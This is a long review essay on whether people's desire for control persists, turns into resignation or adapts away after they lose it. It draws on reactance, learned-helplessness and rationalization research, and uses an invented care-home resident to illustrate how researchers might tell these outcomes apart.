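# Whether the desire for control persists or fades after people lose it

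## What would it mean for a desire for control to fade?

Control is the power to change what happens by one's own choice or action, alone or together with others. People lose it when they move into a nursing home, go to prison, lose a job or live through a coup. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people behave afterwards, but it is harder to find out whether those people still want the control they lost. Writers were arguing about that question long before anyone ran an experiment.

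In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1552 or 1553, Étienne de la Boétie asked why so many people obey a tyrant whose only power is what they give him. His first answer was custom. He compared people to a horse that at first fights the bit and later enjoys showing off its harness. Much of his argument, though, is about generations. People conquered by a tyrant submit because they must, while their children, who have known nothing else, obey without regret. A nation can lose its love of liberty this way even if no one person stops loving it, a change social scientists call cohort replacement. Elsewhere la Boétie wrote as if the conquered themselves quickly forgot their liberty, though he thought a few people never get used to subjection.

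Rousseau wrote of individual slaves in *The Social Contract* (1762) that they "lose everything in their chains, even the desire of escaping from them." Aristotle had taught that some people are slaves by nature. Rousseau replied that Aristotle had taken the effect for the cause, and that slavery produces the slavish character which then seems to justify it. He did not think people's contentment showed that their subjection was acceptable, since people can find tranquillity in a dungeon too. Whether it harms people to lose control they no longer want is a separate moral dispute. AI revives the question of whether the desire for control fades because governments and employers may come to leave decisions to systems that the people affected cannot practically alter or remove. Those people will press to get the decisions back only if they still want them.

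Neither writer had much evidence. La Boétie relied partly on a story about the Spartan lawgiver Lycurgus, who raised one puppy in the kitchen and its littermate in the fields. When he set a bowl of soup and a hare before them, each dog ran to what it knew. To find better evidence, a researcher first has to decide what might fade.

### Control over what?

The simplest kind of control is control over outcomes. *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock, 2023) uses a "make-a-difference" measure, in which a person controls an outcome to the extent that it is more likely given one response than another. Suppose a nurse comes within ten minutes 90% of the time when a patient rings the bell and 20% of the time when the patient does not. The patient's control is the difference, 70 percentage points. If the nurse comes 90% of the time either way, the patient gets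 excellent service but has no control over it.

Cramer and colleagues gave each of almost 500 undergraduates one of ten scenarios in which the aim was to get a short time period. Some students chose among identical options, and others among options that differed in ways they could not see. Choosing between identical options gives a person no control over the outcome.

Procedural control, or voice, is a say in how someone makes a decision, whatever the outcome. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker started research on it in the 1970s. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, explains that they separated decision control, the ability to shape the final outcome directly, from process control, the ability to influence the evidence and arguments. Two people haggling have both. In a trial with opposing lawyers, the two sides give the decision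 to a judge but keep their influence over the process. When an inquisitor both gathers the evidence and rules on it, they have neither.

A New Jersey court reform in the 1980s showed, by accident, how much people want to be heard. To relieve court congestion, the state began sending car-accident suits worth up to $15,000 to a short, nonbinding arbitration hearing. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, and suits took longer to end, because litigants passed up a quick settlement for the chance of a hearing. In surveys, they most often said they wanted to tell their side of the story, and they rated this above winning or saving money. MacCoun warns that this desire leaves people open to manipulation. An authority could grant people a hearing and nothing else, and their satisfaction would not prove that they had stopped wanting to decide the outcome.

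Collective control is people's shared control over those who govern them. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) calls for people to have an "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious" influence on the state, meaning roughly that each person shares in it, it does not depend on anyone's goodwill, and it works. This influence must also push the state in a direction they find acceptable. By the make-a-difference measure, a single voter has almost no control, because the same party almost always wins whichever way she votes, but the electorate has a great deal. So a coup can take away collective control that a citizen minds losing very much, while hardly changing what she could bring about by herself.

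### Wanting, expecting, trying and doing well

*A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) analysed more than 100 terms related to control and distinguished objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. These are roughly what a person can do, what they believe they can do, and what happens when they act. The desire for control is different from all three, but people often read studies of those three as studies of the desire.

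The most common substitute for measuring people's desire for control is measuring whether they expect to have it. The US National Cancer Institute's *Behavioral Research* describes Rotter's 1966 locus-of-control scale, a questionnaire that makes people choose between two statements. One pair sets "I have often found that what is going to happen will happen" against the view that trusting fate never turns out as well as deciding on a course of action. A prisoner might pick the fatalist statement because it accurately describes prison, and still want control as much as anyone. To measure his desire for control, a researcher would have to ask whether he would like to make his own decisions.

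People try to get control when they want it and think they can get it. Someone who badly wants control but sees no chance of getting it will probably not try, and an observer who counts complaints or escape attempts will wrongly conclude that they don't want it. Wellbeing is separate from both wanting and trying. A resident might thrive on choices she never asked for, or find them a burden. Self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, predicts that lacking it harms even people who don't want it.

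### What can follow a loss

After a person loses control, their desire for it may follow one of four patterns, and only in the last does it fade. The desire may grow stronger, and the person fights. (Psychologists call the urge to recover a threatened freedom reactance.) It may stay about as strong as before, with the person using whatever openings appear. The person may become resigned, still wanting control but no longer trying to get it. Or they may form an adaptive preference, meaning that they stop wanting what they cannot have because their options have narrowed.

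Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, based his idea of adaptive preferences on the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and sincerely decides that they are sour. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, defines such preferences by their covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of the explanation for the preference. He contrasts this with character planning, where someone sees that her options have shrunk and deliberately teaches herself to like what remains. The two look much the same from outside. Elster noticed that people who adapt as the fox does usually come to think less of what they cannot have, often more than they need to, while planners come to think more of what they have. Colburn treats these differences as descriptions and does not base the distinction on them. If he is right about covertness, there is little point in asking people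 whether they have adapted, because they will sincerely say that what they lost was not worth wanting.

Two other processes can leave a group looking adapted when nobody in it has adapted. One is preference falsification, stating a preference other than one's own because of social or political pressure. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, modelled it to explain why revolutions surprise everybody. Put the existing order at 0 and the opposition's programme at 1. Let *x* be the position a person would take in a secret ballot and *y* the position the person takes in public. The person picks the *y* that maximises

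V(*y*) = R(*y*) + N(1 − |*x* − *y*|),

where R is the reward for being known to hold *y*, and N is the satisfaction of being honest, which peaks when *y* equals *x*. Someone who privately wants change (*x* = 1) will back the government in public as long as the extra reward for doing so exceeds N(1) − N(0), the full price of the lie. Because the reward for joining a side rises with the size of that side, a small growth in visible opposition tips a few people over, and their defection tips others. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure.

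Kuran's model explains well how people can hide a desire. It cannot show that desires never fade, because Kuran assumes that private preferences are fixed.

The other process is selection, in which the people who mind most leave. Suppose 40 of a home's 100 residents mind the lack of choice. If 20 of those 40 move out, the share who mind falls from 40% to 25%, even though nobody's attitude has changed. A researcher who surveys only the remaining residents will report that residents get used to it.

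### "I don't mind"

Margaret, an invented example, is 84 and has lived for two years in a care home where staff decide when she gets up, what she eats and who sits next to her. A researcher asks her in the day room, with a carer standing nearby, whether she would like to decide more of this herself, and she answers, "I don't mind."

Taken at face value, her answer rules out both a rebound and a steady desire for control, but she may be hiding either one. Finding out which explanation is right requires more than her answer.

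| Why she says it | Staff offer her the choices again | The researcher asks her alone | The researcher measures her well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hides a steady or growing wish (falsification) | She takes them at once, if she trusts that nobody will hold it against her | She says that she minds, perhaps angrily | Probably worse than before she moved in, if she can answer in confidence |
| Resignation | She hesitates, then takes them when she sees that they are real | She would like to choose and sees no point in asking | Probably low, with some recovery once the choices return |
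| Adaptive preference | She shrugs, or tries them and finds to her surprise that she likes them | The same answer | She may report a good life, whatever her health is doing |
| She never minded, and those who did have left (selection) | She declines, as she would have on her first day; people who moved out would have accepted | The same answer | Much as it always was |

Handing control back is the most informative of these tests, for a reason that comes from political theory. Lukes (2021), in *Power: A Radical View*, argues that people's wants may themselves be a product of a system that works against their interests, in which case an observer will see no conflict. The political scientists Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger had raised a difficulty with such claims. When people fail to demand what a theorist thinks they should want, power may have silenced them or the theorist may be wrong,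 and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. Lukes answers that the people concerned decide this, not the theorist, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and independently of whoever holds power over them. Margaret, for example, does not have those conditions if her carer sighs while offering her a choice of breakfast.

In *Consenting to Domination?*, a paper about caste, Rafanell and Gorringe criticise Lukes for treating what people do as the result of durable social structures when it also creates those structures. They reject the idea that people absorb norms that then steer their behaviour. If they are right, researchers should find people hiding their desire for control, or resigning themselves to not having it, far more often than people who have really stopped wanting it. Giving people control back can provide evidence for or against this prediction.

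Margaret's response to the offer may not show whether her desire for control has faded. She may refuse because she does not believe the offer, because she is tired or ill, or because she has lost the confidence to choose after two years without practice. If she accepts quickly, she may have been resigned to losing control while still wanting it, or she may have had a shallow adaptive preference, in which she stopped valuing control only because it was out of reach. Asking her in private whether she wants control, before making the offer, would help separate these two cases. A wish that appears on the first morning was probably there all along, while one that grows over six months of choosing may be new.

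Researchers often can't give people control back, so they rely on comparisons instead. Lukes praises Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring, equally polluted cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary, which US Steel dominated, waited until 1962. The comparison makes Gary's delay look much less like indifference, although the cities could have differed in many other ways.

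Surveys are still the cheapest source of evidence. Asking people in private makes them less likely to hide what they want, but it doesn't help with adaptive preferences, which people report truthfully. MacCoun concedes that in interviews "talk is cheap" and looks for behaviour to compare with the answers. In federal courts in nine states, litigants could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Their judgement of how fair the procedure had been predicted acceptance more strongly than the size of the award did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). People who say they care about procedure do seem to act on it when money is at stake. Choices like these are better evidence of what people want than survey answers are, provided that the options are real and the chooser knows it. Protest, complaint and exit are evidence of trying, and a riot is good evidence of what people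 want, but the absence of such actions is very weak evidence.

Well-being scores are evidence of how people fare, not of whether they still want control. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that, in general, people who have adapted may report more satisfaction than their circumstances warrant. A low score does not reveal an unmet wish for control either, since people enter care homes because they are frail or bereaved, and both make people unhappy. The best remedy, though expensive, is to measure the same people before and repeatedly after the loss, and to follow those who leave. A researcher who first meets a resident in her third year cannot know whether she protested when she arrived.

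## How do people react when control is first taken away?

Most of what psychologists know about the first minutes and days after a loss of control comes from short experiments, many of them on students. Much of this work builds on the theory of reactance, which the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. Brehm supposed that people believe they are free to do particular things, and that if somebody threatens or removes one of these freedoms, they feel an urge to get it back. His theory therefore started from specific freedoms rather than control in general.

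*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes reactance as a sequence. A person must first have a freedom, which means knowing about it and feeling able to use it. When something threatens or removes it, the person experiences reactance and tries to restore the freedom. Sometimes the person does the forbidden thing, as when underage college students drank more after the United States raised the drinking age from 18 to 21. A student who can't get a drink may instead watch friends drink or become hostile toward whoever made the rule. More severe threats produce stronger reactance. Brehm also expected stronger reactance when nothing else could meet the same need, but few researchers have tested this.

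People also come to like something more when they can't have it. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes a 1966 experiment in which people expected to choose a record as a gift. They rated one record as much more desirable after learning that they could not have it. So reactance affects what people want as well as what they do, although wanting a record more is not the same as wanting to do the choosing.

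Reactance has two weaknesses as evidence about the desire for control. Rosenberg and colleagues note that it can occur even over a freedom the person does not especially want, so anger on the first day doesn't prove that someone valued the control beforehand. Researchers also seldom measure the urge to regain control, and someone can be furious about a rule without wanting any part in making rules. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, point out that attempts to measure the urge have mostly measured angry feelings and counterarguments instead, and that the claim that reactance is a motive "largely remains a theoretical assumption."

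The reaction has at least been found in large samples outside the student laboratory. In *Reactance revisited*, Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021) asked 973 Germans about scenarios in which COVID-19 vaccination was compulsory, which removes the freedom to refuse, or scarce, which removes the freedom to accept. They replicated the effects in a preregistered study of 1,394 Americans, publishing their plan before they collected the data. Both studies measured reactions to imagined scenarios.

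### From resistance to giving up

Brehm's theory seemed to conflict with learned helplessness, in which people who have been through a bad situation they could not control fail to escape the next one. In 1975 Camille Wortman and Brehm proposed that people first resist the loss of control and later give up.

Margaret, the invented care-home resident, ran her own house for sixty years, so she arrives expecting to decide when she gets up. When a carer wakes her at seven on the first morning, she objects. While she still thinks arguing might work, she tries harder, complaining to the manager and then getting her daughter to ring. This extra effort to get control is called reactance. But each refusal lowers her estimate of her chances, and eventually she expects to fail whatever she does. She then becomes helpless, meaning that she makes less effort than she would have if nothing had gone wrong,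 and she stops asking even for things the staff would gladly give her.

A resident who arrives after years on a hospital ward, expecting no say, would give up without resisting first. The more a person cares about a freedom, such as sleeping late, the harder they fight its loss at first and the more completely they give up afterwards.

The curve tracks only effort, so Margaret at the bottom of it could be resigned or could have stopped caring when she gets up.

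Some experiments fit the curve well. In 1975 Susan Roth and Larry Kubal found that briefly having no control made people more persistent and more successful on hard puzzles, while repeatedly having none produced helplessness. In a 1988 paper, *Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems*, Mario Mikulincer sorted undergraduates by how they usually explain bad events and gave them no unsolvable problems, one, or four. After one problem, the students who tend to blame themselves were more frustrated and hostile than those who blame circumstances, and they did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent and did worse. People who think results depend on them presumably start out expecting control, so this is roughly what Wortman and Brehm would predict.

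Other results fit Wortman and Brehm's model less well. *Personal control in organizations*, a thesis that applied the model to work goals and requests for feedback, found no support for its predictions about how individuals respond to outcomes they cannot control. The results matched learned helplessness instead. The sociologist Peggy Thoits called the experimental evidence inconsistent on whether uncontrollable stress leads to giving up or renewed effort. In 2025 Jason Siegel and Benjamin Rosenberg proposed a "reactive spiral," in which a second threat soon after the first makes people more sensitive to threats. Wortman and Brehm's model could accommodate this, because such people might not yet have reached the peak of the curve. The model is hard to refute because it does not specify how many failures bring a person to that peak. A researcher who finds extra effort can place the participants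 before it, and one who finds surrender can place them after it.

### Trying to get autonomy back

Self-determination theory holds that autonomy is a basic psychological need, so people who lose it should try to recover it, as a hungry person looks for food. But most studies had found only that people lost interest in whatever they were doing. In *Restoration process of the need for autonomy*, Radel and colleagues (2011) suggested that these studies had missed an early stage. Borrowing from a model of how the body responds to prolonged stress, they proposed that people first react with alarm and try to restore their autonomy, then stop trying and look for other satisfactions if the deprivation continues.

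The three experiments tested only people's initial reaction to losing autonomy, so the idea that they later give up remained a hypothesis. In the first two, words related to autonomy came to mind more easily for people in a controlling situation, and people were more drawn to those words. In the third, people whose autonomy was threatened went along less with others' judgements and relied more on their own.

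In *Restoration processes after need thwarting*, Radel, Pelletier and Sarrazin (2012) then asked who tries to regain autonomy. Students at the University of Ottawa filled in a personality questionnaire. Some then spent a minute reading an invented result, which began "You are the type who needs to be directed" and predicted that they would have a job requiring no initiative and tend to be controlled in love. The others got no result. Everyone then played solitaire Mahjong, a tile-matching game, for six minutes.

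Pressing a special key in the game opened a window with an order to remove certain tiles, and the player could not continue without obeying. The researchers secretly counted the presses, treating each as a small surrender of autonomy. In a pilot study of 48 students, those who generally acted from their own interests and values pressed the key less (a correlation of −0.29). In another pilot study, of 34 students, those who pressed it more felt they had less choice (−0.37).

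The first experiment had 44 participants, half of whom had played Mahjong more than ten times and half never. The insulting result made little difference on average (2.63 presses against 2.45). However, experienced players who had read it used the key less than those who had not, while novices who had read it used the key more. The standardised effect was 0.36 for experienced players, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and 0.59 for novices.

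Experienced players differ from novices in more than confidence, so the second experiment used 96 novices and manipulated how competent they felt. After a minute's practice, the experimenter either admired the player's speed or said "Ouch!" and remarked that they didn't seem very skilled. Discouraged players pressed the key 9.00 times on average, compared with 3.48 times for praised players. Praised players who had read the insulting result pressed it less than praised players who had not (0.27), while discouraged players who had read it pressed the key more (0.24, again with p = 0.06). Only the players who felt competent tried to regain autonomy, and the others gave up more of it.

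The samples were so small that the exact effect sizes are uncertain, though the same pattern appeared twice. It is less clear what the key measured. A beginner who has just been told she is bad at a game has good reason to want the answers, however she feels about autonomy. That would explain why discouraged players pressed the key so often, but not why the fake personality result made them press it even more. Radel and colleagues concede that choosing to press the key may have made it feel less controlling. The participants also didn't actually lose any control. They read that they were the sort of person who needs directing, and the confident players may just have wanted to prove the test wrong.

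After the game, the students had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. In the first experiment, those who had read the insulting result recognised words such as "free" and "choice" 81 milliseconds faster than neutral words, while the other students were only 7 milliseconds faster. In the second experiment, the differences were 71 and 13 milliseconds. Skill and praise made no difference. Radel and colleagues infer that even the players who gave in were mentally prepared to recover their autonomy. If so, those players were more like people who are resigned than people who have stopped caring. But they had also just read a paragraph about being directed and controlled, which could have brought related words to mind.

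None of these measures involves asking people what they want. The closest work is a pair of 2009 studies by Kennon Sheldon and Alexander Gunz. According to Radel and colleagues, the studies found that the less autonomy people said they were getting, the more they desired experiences that would supply it. This correlation could mean that deprivation creates desire, or that people with a strong desire for autonomy are harder to satisfy.

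Losing autonomy may also make people care more about fair procedure. In three experiments published in 2009, Jan-Willem van Prooijen found that the fairness of a procedure affected participants deprived of autonomy more than those who had plenty of it. Radel and colleagues interpret this as part of the attempt to recover autonomy, because a fair procedure is a sign that a person matters. If they are right, people who can no longer decide the outcome may become especially grateful for a hearing, a weakness MacCoun thought authorities could exploit.

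### Making peace with what is settled

Another line of research predicts almost the reverse of reactance, that people will rationalize a restriction once it looks settled, judging it as better or less important. Dissonance theorists had long studied how people justify their own past choices. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, asked whether people also justify outcomes they did not choose, even before those outcomes occur.

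In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, researchers gave 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and the Stanford campus one of five versions of a survey. The versions gave different predictions from supposedly reliable experts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. Respondents then rated how desirable each presidency would be. Republicans rated a Bush presidency less desirable when he seemed likely to lose, and a Gore presidency more desirable when Gore seemed likely to win. Democrats also rated a Gore presidency lower as his chances fell, but the rise in their ratings of a Bush presidency was only marginally significant. People with no party affiliation showed no such shift.

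People in the first study may have been following the crowd, because a poll prediction also tells them what others think. So in the second study Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the trustees put the chance of a tuition change at 20%, 50% or 80%. Students found a very large increase less undesirable when it seemed more likely, and a very large cut less attractive when it seemed less likely. Likelihood did not affect their opinion of very small changes. In both studies, the key interaction, between how likely the outcome was and how much it mattered to people, works out to a partial eta squared of about 0.06. It accounted for roughly 6% of the variation not explained by the other factors, which is conventionally a medium-sized effect.

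This seems to count against reactance theory, which predicts that students facing an 80% chance of a large rise would be angrier than those facing a 20% chance. Laurin and colleagues tried to settle the conflict by separating restrictions that were certain from those that were not. They had 76 undergraduates read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. A third read nothing more, a third also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the change would definitely come into force, and a third read that it would come into force if officials voted for it, as they probably would. Compared with students who read only the experts' view, those facing certain limits were more favourable to them (a standardised coefficient of 0.26), and those facing probable limits were less favourable (−0.18, p = 0.06). Nearly all of the effect came from frequent drivers, with coefficients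 of 0.41 and −0.40.

A second study, with 258 American adults, tested reactions to a ban on using mobile phones while driving. People said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them when the ban was certain, and more when it was only likely. Participants who read the same text about a ban in India showed neither change, so the wording alone did not suggest that bans are good or bad. The interaction had a partial eta squared of about 0.09. Laurin and colleagues repeated their own result once, but no independent laboratory appears to have published a direct replication.

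The two papers' findings differ somewhat. In Kay's tuition study, judgements of a rise softened steadily as it became more likely. In Laurin's phone study, "somewhat likely" and "very likely" bans provoked the same resistance, and people accepted a ban only when it was certain. Perhaps students see a tuition rise as a cost to get used to rather than a loss of freedom.

Laurin then studied real changes in three field studies in 2018, which the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) describes. The first concerned a San Francisco ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban took effect and 50 the week after, and the later group viewed it more favourably. The two groups were different people, recruited through Facebook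 advertisements, so the most annoyed residents may not have answered.

The second study followed smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. They reported how much of their smoking they did in such places, then reported it again either two days before the law took effect (127 people) or two days after (121). Those asked after it took effect remembered smoking less in these places than they had first reported. Those asked before it took effect did not change their answers. Smokers seem to have played down what they had lost.

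The third study, whose design and analysis Laurin preregistered, is the strongest. Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in early December 2016, in mid-January, and in the three days after Donald Trump's inauguration. After the inauguration, participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about Trump as more negative, even among those who disliked the inauguration performance or had wanted another candidate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, the shift also did not depend on whether people had recently learned something that changed their opinion. People had known since the election that Trump would be president, so certainty alone cannot explain the shift. Laurin thinks the trigger was a sense that the situation had become real.

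Coming to like a policy or a president is different from no longer wanting a say. Laurin did not ask San Franciscans whether they would have liked to vote on the bottle ban. Kay and colleagues asked a similar question, but only to check that large tuition changes mattered more to students than small ones. A separate group of 183 students answered three questions, one of them about how much say students should have in a change of that size. The average across the three questions was higher for large changes than for small ones (6.53 against 5.41 on a nine-point scale), and it did not vary with how likely the change was. This is weak evidence, because the question about a say was not reported separately. Still, it suggests that people can come to accept an outcome while believing as firmly as before that they should have a say in it.

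There is also some doubt about rationalization research because it draws on dissonance theory. In 2024 a large group of laboratories failed to replicate one of the most widely used dissonance experiments. In *When replication fails* (2024), members of the group stress that they tested a single procedure and did not refute the theory. None of the studies by Kay or Laurin used that procedure, so the failure is only a reason for caution about them.

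### What tips people towards resistance or acceptance

Several of these findings suggest that people's reactions depend on how likely they think they are to regain control. Feeling competent raises this estimate, a restriction that is certain to happen lowers it, and the repeated failures in Wortman and Brehm's account gradually reduce it. Schumpe and Leander describe a later theory by Brehm, which predicts that people are most energised when restoring a freedom is hard but possible, and least when it is very easy or impossible. They use it to explain why people resist a coming restriction more than one already in force.

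The more a freedom matters to people, the more strongly they seem to react to losing it, whether they resist or accept the loss. Frequent drivers were both the most resistant to a speed limit that might not take effect and the most accepting of one that was certain to. People who don't care about a freedom have no reason to resist its loss or rationalize it.

Laurin, Kay and colleagues found in *Response to restrictive policies* (2013) that people reacted favourably to such policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. Resistance apparently takes some thought, so a tired or distracted person may accept a rule she would otherwise fight. Rosenberg and Siegel (2021) found that people also need some security before they resist. A controlling message provoked the most reactance in participants who had begun by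 feeling safe and certain. Among those who felt uncertain, it provoked no more than a supportive message did.

Laurin and colleagues doubt that certainty always brings acceptance. For example, they think Americans would be unlikely to rationalize an announcement that the state would arrange all marriages from now on, however final it was. They also suggest that acceptance depends on how permanent a restriction looks to the people under it, and that citizens who have rationalized a regime may turn against it when they see similar regimes fall. If so, acceptance would last only as long as the restriction looked permanent. Laurin and colleagues could easily have tested this by telling participants afterwards that the phone ban had fallen through and checking whether their phones became important to them again, but they did not.

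These studies measured reactions only shortly after people lost control. The Mahjong game lasted six minutes, Mikulincer's students were given at most four unsolvable problems, and the tuition and phone-ban participants answered in one sitting. Laurin followed Americans for about seven weeks, but the last survey came within three days of the inauguration. Margaret might have reacted like the participants in any of these studies during her first week in the care home, but the studies don't show whether her anger or acceptance would have lasted until her second week.

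## Is giving up learned, and does it end the wish for control?

The second half of Wortman and Brehm's curve, in which people stop trying, is based on research that began with dogs. In the mid-1960s, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania who were giving dogs electric shocks to study fear noticed by accident that most of these dogs later made no lasting effort to escape shocks, even when they easily could have.

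Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, suspected that the dogs gave up because nothing they did had made any difference. The dogs still failed to escape when the later shocks were stronger, which suggests that they had not just got used to the shock. Dogs paralysed with the drug curare during the first shocks also failed later, though they could not have learned a movement that eased the pain and then got in the way of escaping.

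### Three groups of dogs

Seligman and Maier tested this suspicion in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967) with three groups of eight dogs. They strapped each dog in the first two groups into a cloth hammock, with a panel on either side of its head, and gave it 64 shocks over about an hour and a half. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the second group got shocks matched in length to the first group's average, but their panels did nothing. The third group got no shocks.

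The next day the researchers put each dog in a box with two compartments and a shoulder-high barrier between them. Ten seconds after the lights dimmed, a current ran through the floor until the dog jumped the barrier or 50 seconds had passed. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks did about as well as those that had never had any, failing to escape on an average of 2.63 and 2.25 of the ten trials. The dogs that had lacked control failed on an average of 7.25. Six of those eight failed at least nine times, and five of the six failed every trial when tested again a week later.

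The groups were small, and Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the first group because they never learned to press the panel. But Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, report that two thirds of the about 150 dogs given inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969 became helpless. The other third escaped normally, and about 5% of dogs failed to escape even without any earlier shock. Maier and Seligman think the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory may explain these exceptions.

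### Learning that nothing works

The first two groups went through the same pain, so only the effect of their actions can explain the difference. Psychologists call that effect contingency and calculate it the same way as the patient's control over the nurse, by subtracting one chance from the other.

Suppose a dog that can't control its shocks turns its head during 20 of 64 shocks, and 5 of those shocks stop within two seconds. It keeps its head still during the other 44, and 11 of those stop within two seconds. The chance is 25% either way, so the contingency between head-turning and the shock stopping is zero. A dog that remembered only the five turns after which the shock soon stopped would think head-turning worked. It must also keep track of what happens when it keeps its head still to learn that turning makes no difference. An outcome is uncontrollable when the contingency is zero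 for everything the animal can do.

Most learning theorists in 1967 did not believe that animals could learn that their actions had no effect. Seligman and Maier argued that the dogs given inescapable shocks had learned this and expected it to hold in the new box as well. They thought this expectation gave the dogs less reason to try and made success harder to notice. About a third of the helpless dogs jumped the barrier and escaped once after a few trials, but then went back to taking the shock. Dogs that had not been through inescapable shock usually needed only one success to learn to escape.

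Seligman and Maier found that earlier control protected dogs against these effects, and they called this immunization. They gave nine dogs ten escapable shocks in the box, then a session of inescapable shock in the hammock, then another turn in the box. These dogs escaped normally. Nine dogs whose first ten shocks in the box had been inescapable did not, so the protection came from control rather than familiarity with the box. In the hammock, the protected dogs also pressed the useless panels more than dogs without that experience, much as Wortman and Brehm would expect of anyone used to having control.

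Overmier and Seligman had found that dogs were helpless 24 hours after a single session of inescapable shock but normal after 48 hours. This did not fit the theory, because an animal that has learned that nothing works should not forget it in two days. The five dogs that still failed after a week had also failed in the box on the first day, which gave them a second bad experience.

### The theory turned round

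In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that they had got their theory of learned helplessness backwards. They now think that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and that animals learn that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, most of it from experiments on male rats, some of which could stop shocks to their tails by turning a wheel while others could not.

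The passivity depends on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of brainstem cells, about a third of which release serotonin. Prolonged inescapable shock strongly activates these serotonin cells, and the serotonin they release increases fear in one part of the brain and inhibits escape in another. Destroying the nucleus prevents the passivity, and stimulating it with a drug produces the passivity without any shock. A rat can therefore become passive without having learned that its actions are futile.

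Other parts of the brain excite the raphe nucleus about equally whether or not the rat has control. But when a rat finds that turning the wheel stops the shock, part of its medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, becomes active and inhibits the raphe nucleus. When researchers in Maier's laboratory switched off this prefrontal region in rats that had control, the rats still turned the wheel just as well but later behaved as though they had been helpless. When the researchers stimulated the region in rats without control, those rats later escaped well.

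This account also explains immunization. An experience of control changes the prefrontal pathway, so later shocks activate it even when the rat can't stop them. Young rats that had controlled a shock at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later. Stimulating the prefrontal region without any shock gave no protection, so the protection depends on learning control during something unpleasant.

Baratta and colleagues explain the two-day limit by proposing that raphe cells stay oversensitive for a few days after inescapable shock and then recover. This does not explain Maier and Seligman's 1976 report that rats still failed to escape a week after a single session, and that dogs did so after several sessions.

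Having control apparently protects an animal only if its brain detects that control. Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males but later behaved as if they had never had control. They seem to learn the response as a habit, using a part of the brain that does not detect whether the action causes the result. When researchers blocked a dopamine receptor in the prefrontal region, female rats used the system that does detect this and were protected.

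Control does not reduce every effect of stress either. Rats that could stop the shock lost interest in sugar water and cut back their wheel running as much as rats that could not. Their stress hormones rose as much and for as long, and their immune systems, heart rate and other automatic functions changed in similar ways. Both groups also became more defensive towards threats that rats fear by instinct. Around 1970, however, Jay Weiss found fewer stomach ulcers in rats with control, so control may reduce some bodily effects but not others. Even so, stress hormones would be a poor guide to whether a care-home resident misses making decisions.

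### People and unpleasant noises

In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) repeated the three-group experiment on 96 students, using a loud tone instead of shock. One group could stop the tone by pressing a button, one had a button that did nothing, and one heard no tones. All three groups then had to stop a tone by sliding a knob to one end of a box on one trial and to the other end on the next. Students who had pressed the useless button failed on more than half of the 18 trials. The other groups failed on 13% and 11%.

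Hiroto did not match the amount of noise between the two groups. Students whose button did nothing heard five seconds of it each time, while those whose button worked heard an average of 1.4 seconds, although both groups rated it about equally unpleasant. He also recruited only students with extreme scores on a locus-of-control questionnaire, which may have exaggerated how much that trait matters.

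He told half the students that stopping the tone in the second task depended on their skill, and the other half that the experimenter controlled the solution and they could only guess. Those who thought they were guessing were slower and prevented the tone about half as often (3.2 times against 6.1). This effect was the same whether or not they had been through the inescapable noise. So people may try less simply because they are told that someone else controls the outcome.

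*The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (Wang and Delgado, 2021) examined what happens when control comes back. People in a brain scanner saw a coloured shape as a warning before each tone. They could press one button to try to avoid the tone, which they believed would work if they timed it right, or another to give up. Giving up always brought two seconds of tone, and a failed attempt brought four.

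At first, no attempt worked. The researchers analysed results from 22 people, who tried on about 12 of every 16 trials in the early runs and on 9.14 of 16 in a later run with a new shape. Then, without telling them, the researchers let about half of the attempts succeed. Within minutes people became less passive, trying on 14.64 of 16.

A fresh start or boredom with giving up could account for some of the recovery, because everyone went through the runs in the same order and no comparison group continued without control. People who had tried less at the beginning also tried less once trying worked, which suggests that some recover less fully than others. The brain results add little. People whose medial prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to the return of control increased their attempts more, but Wang and Delgado found this in an exploratory analysis after their planned comparison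 had shown nothing in that region.

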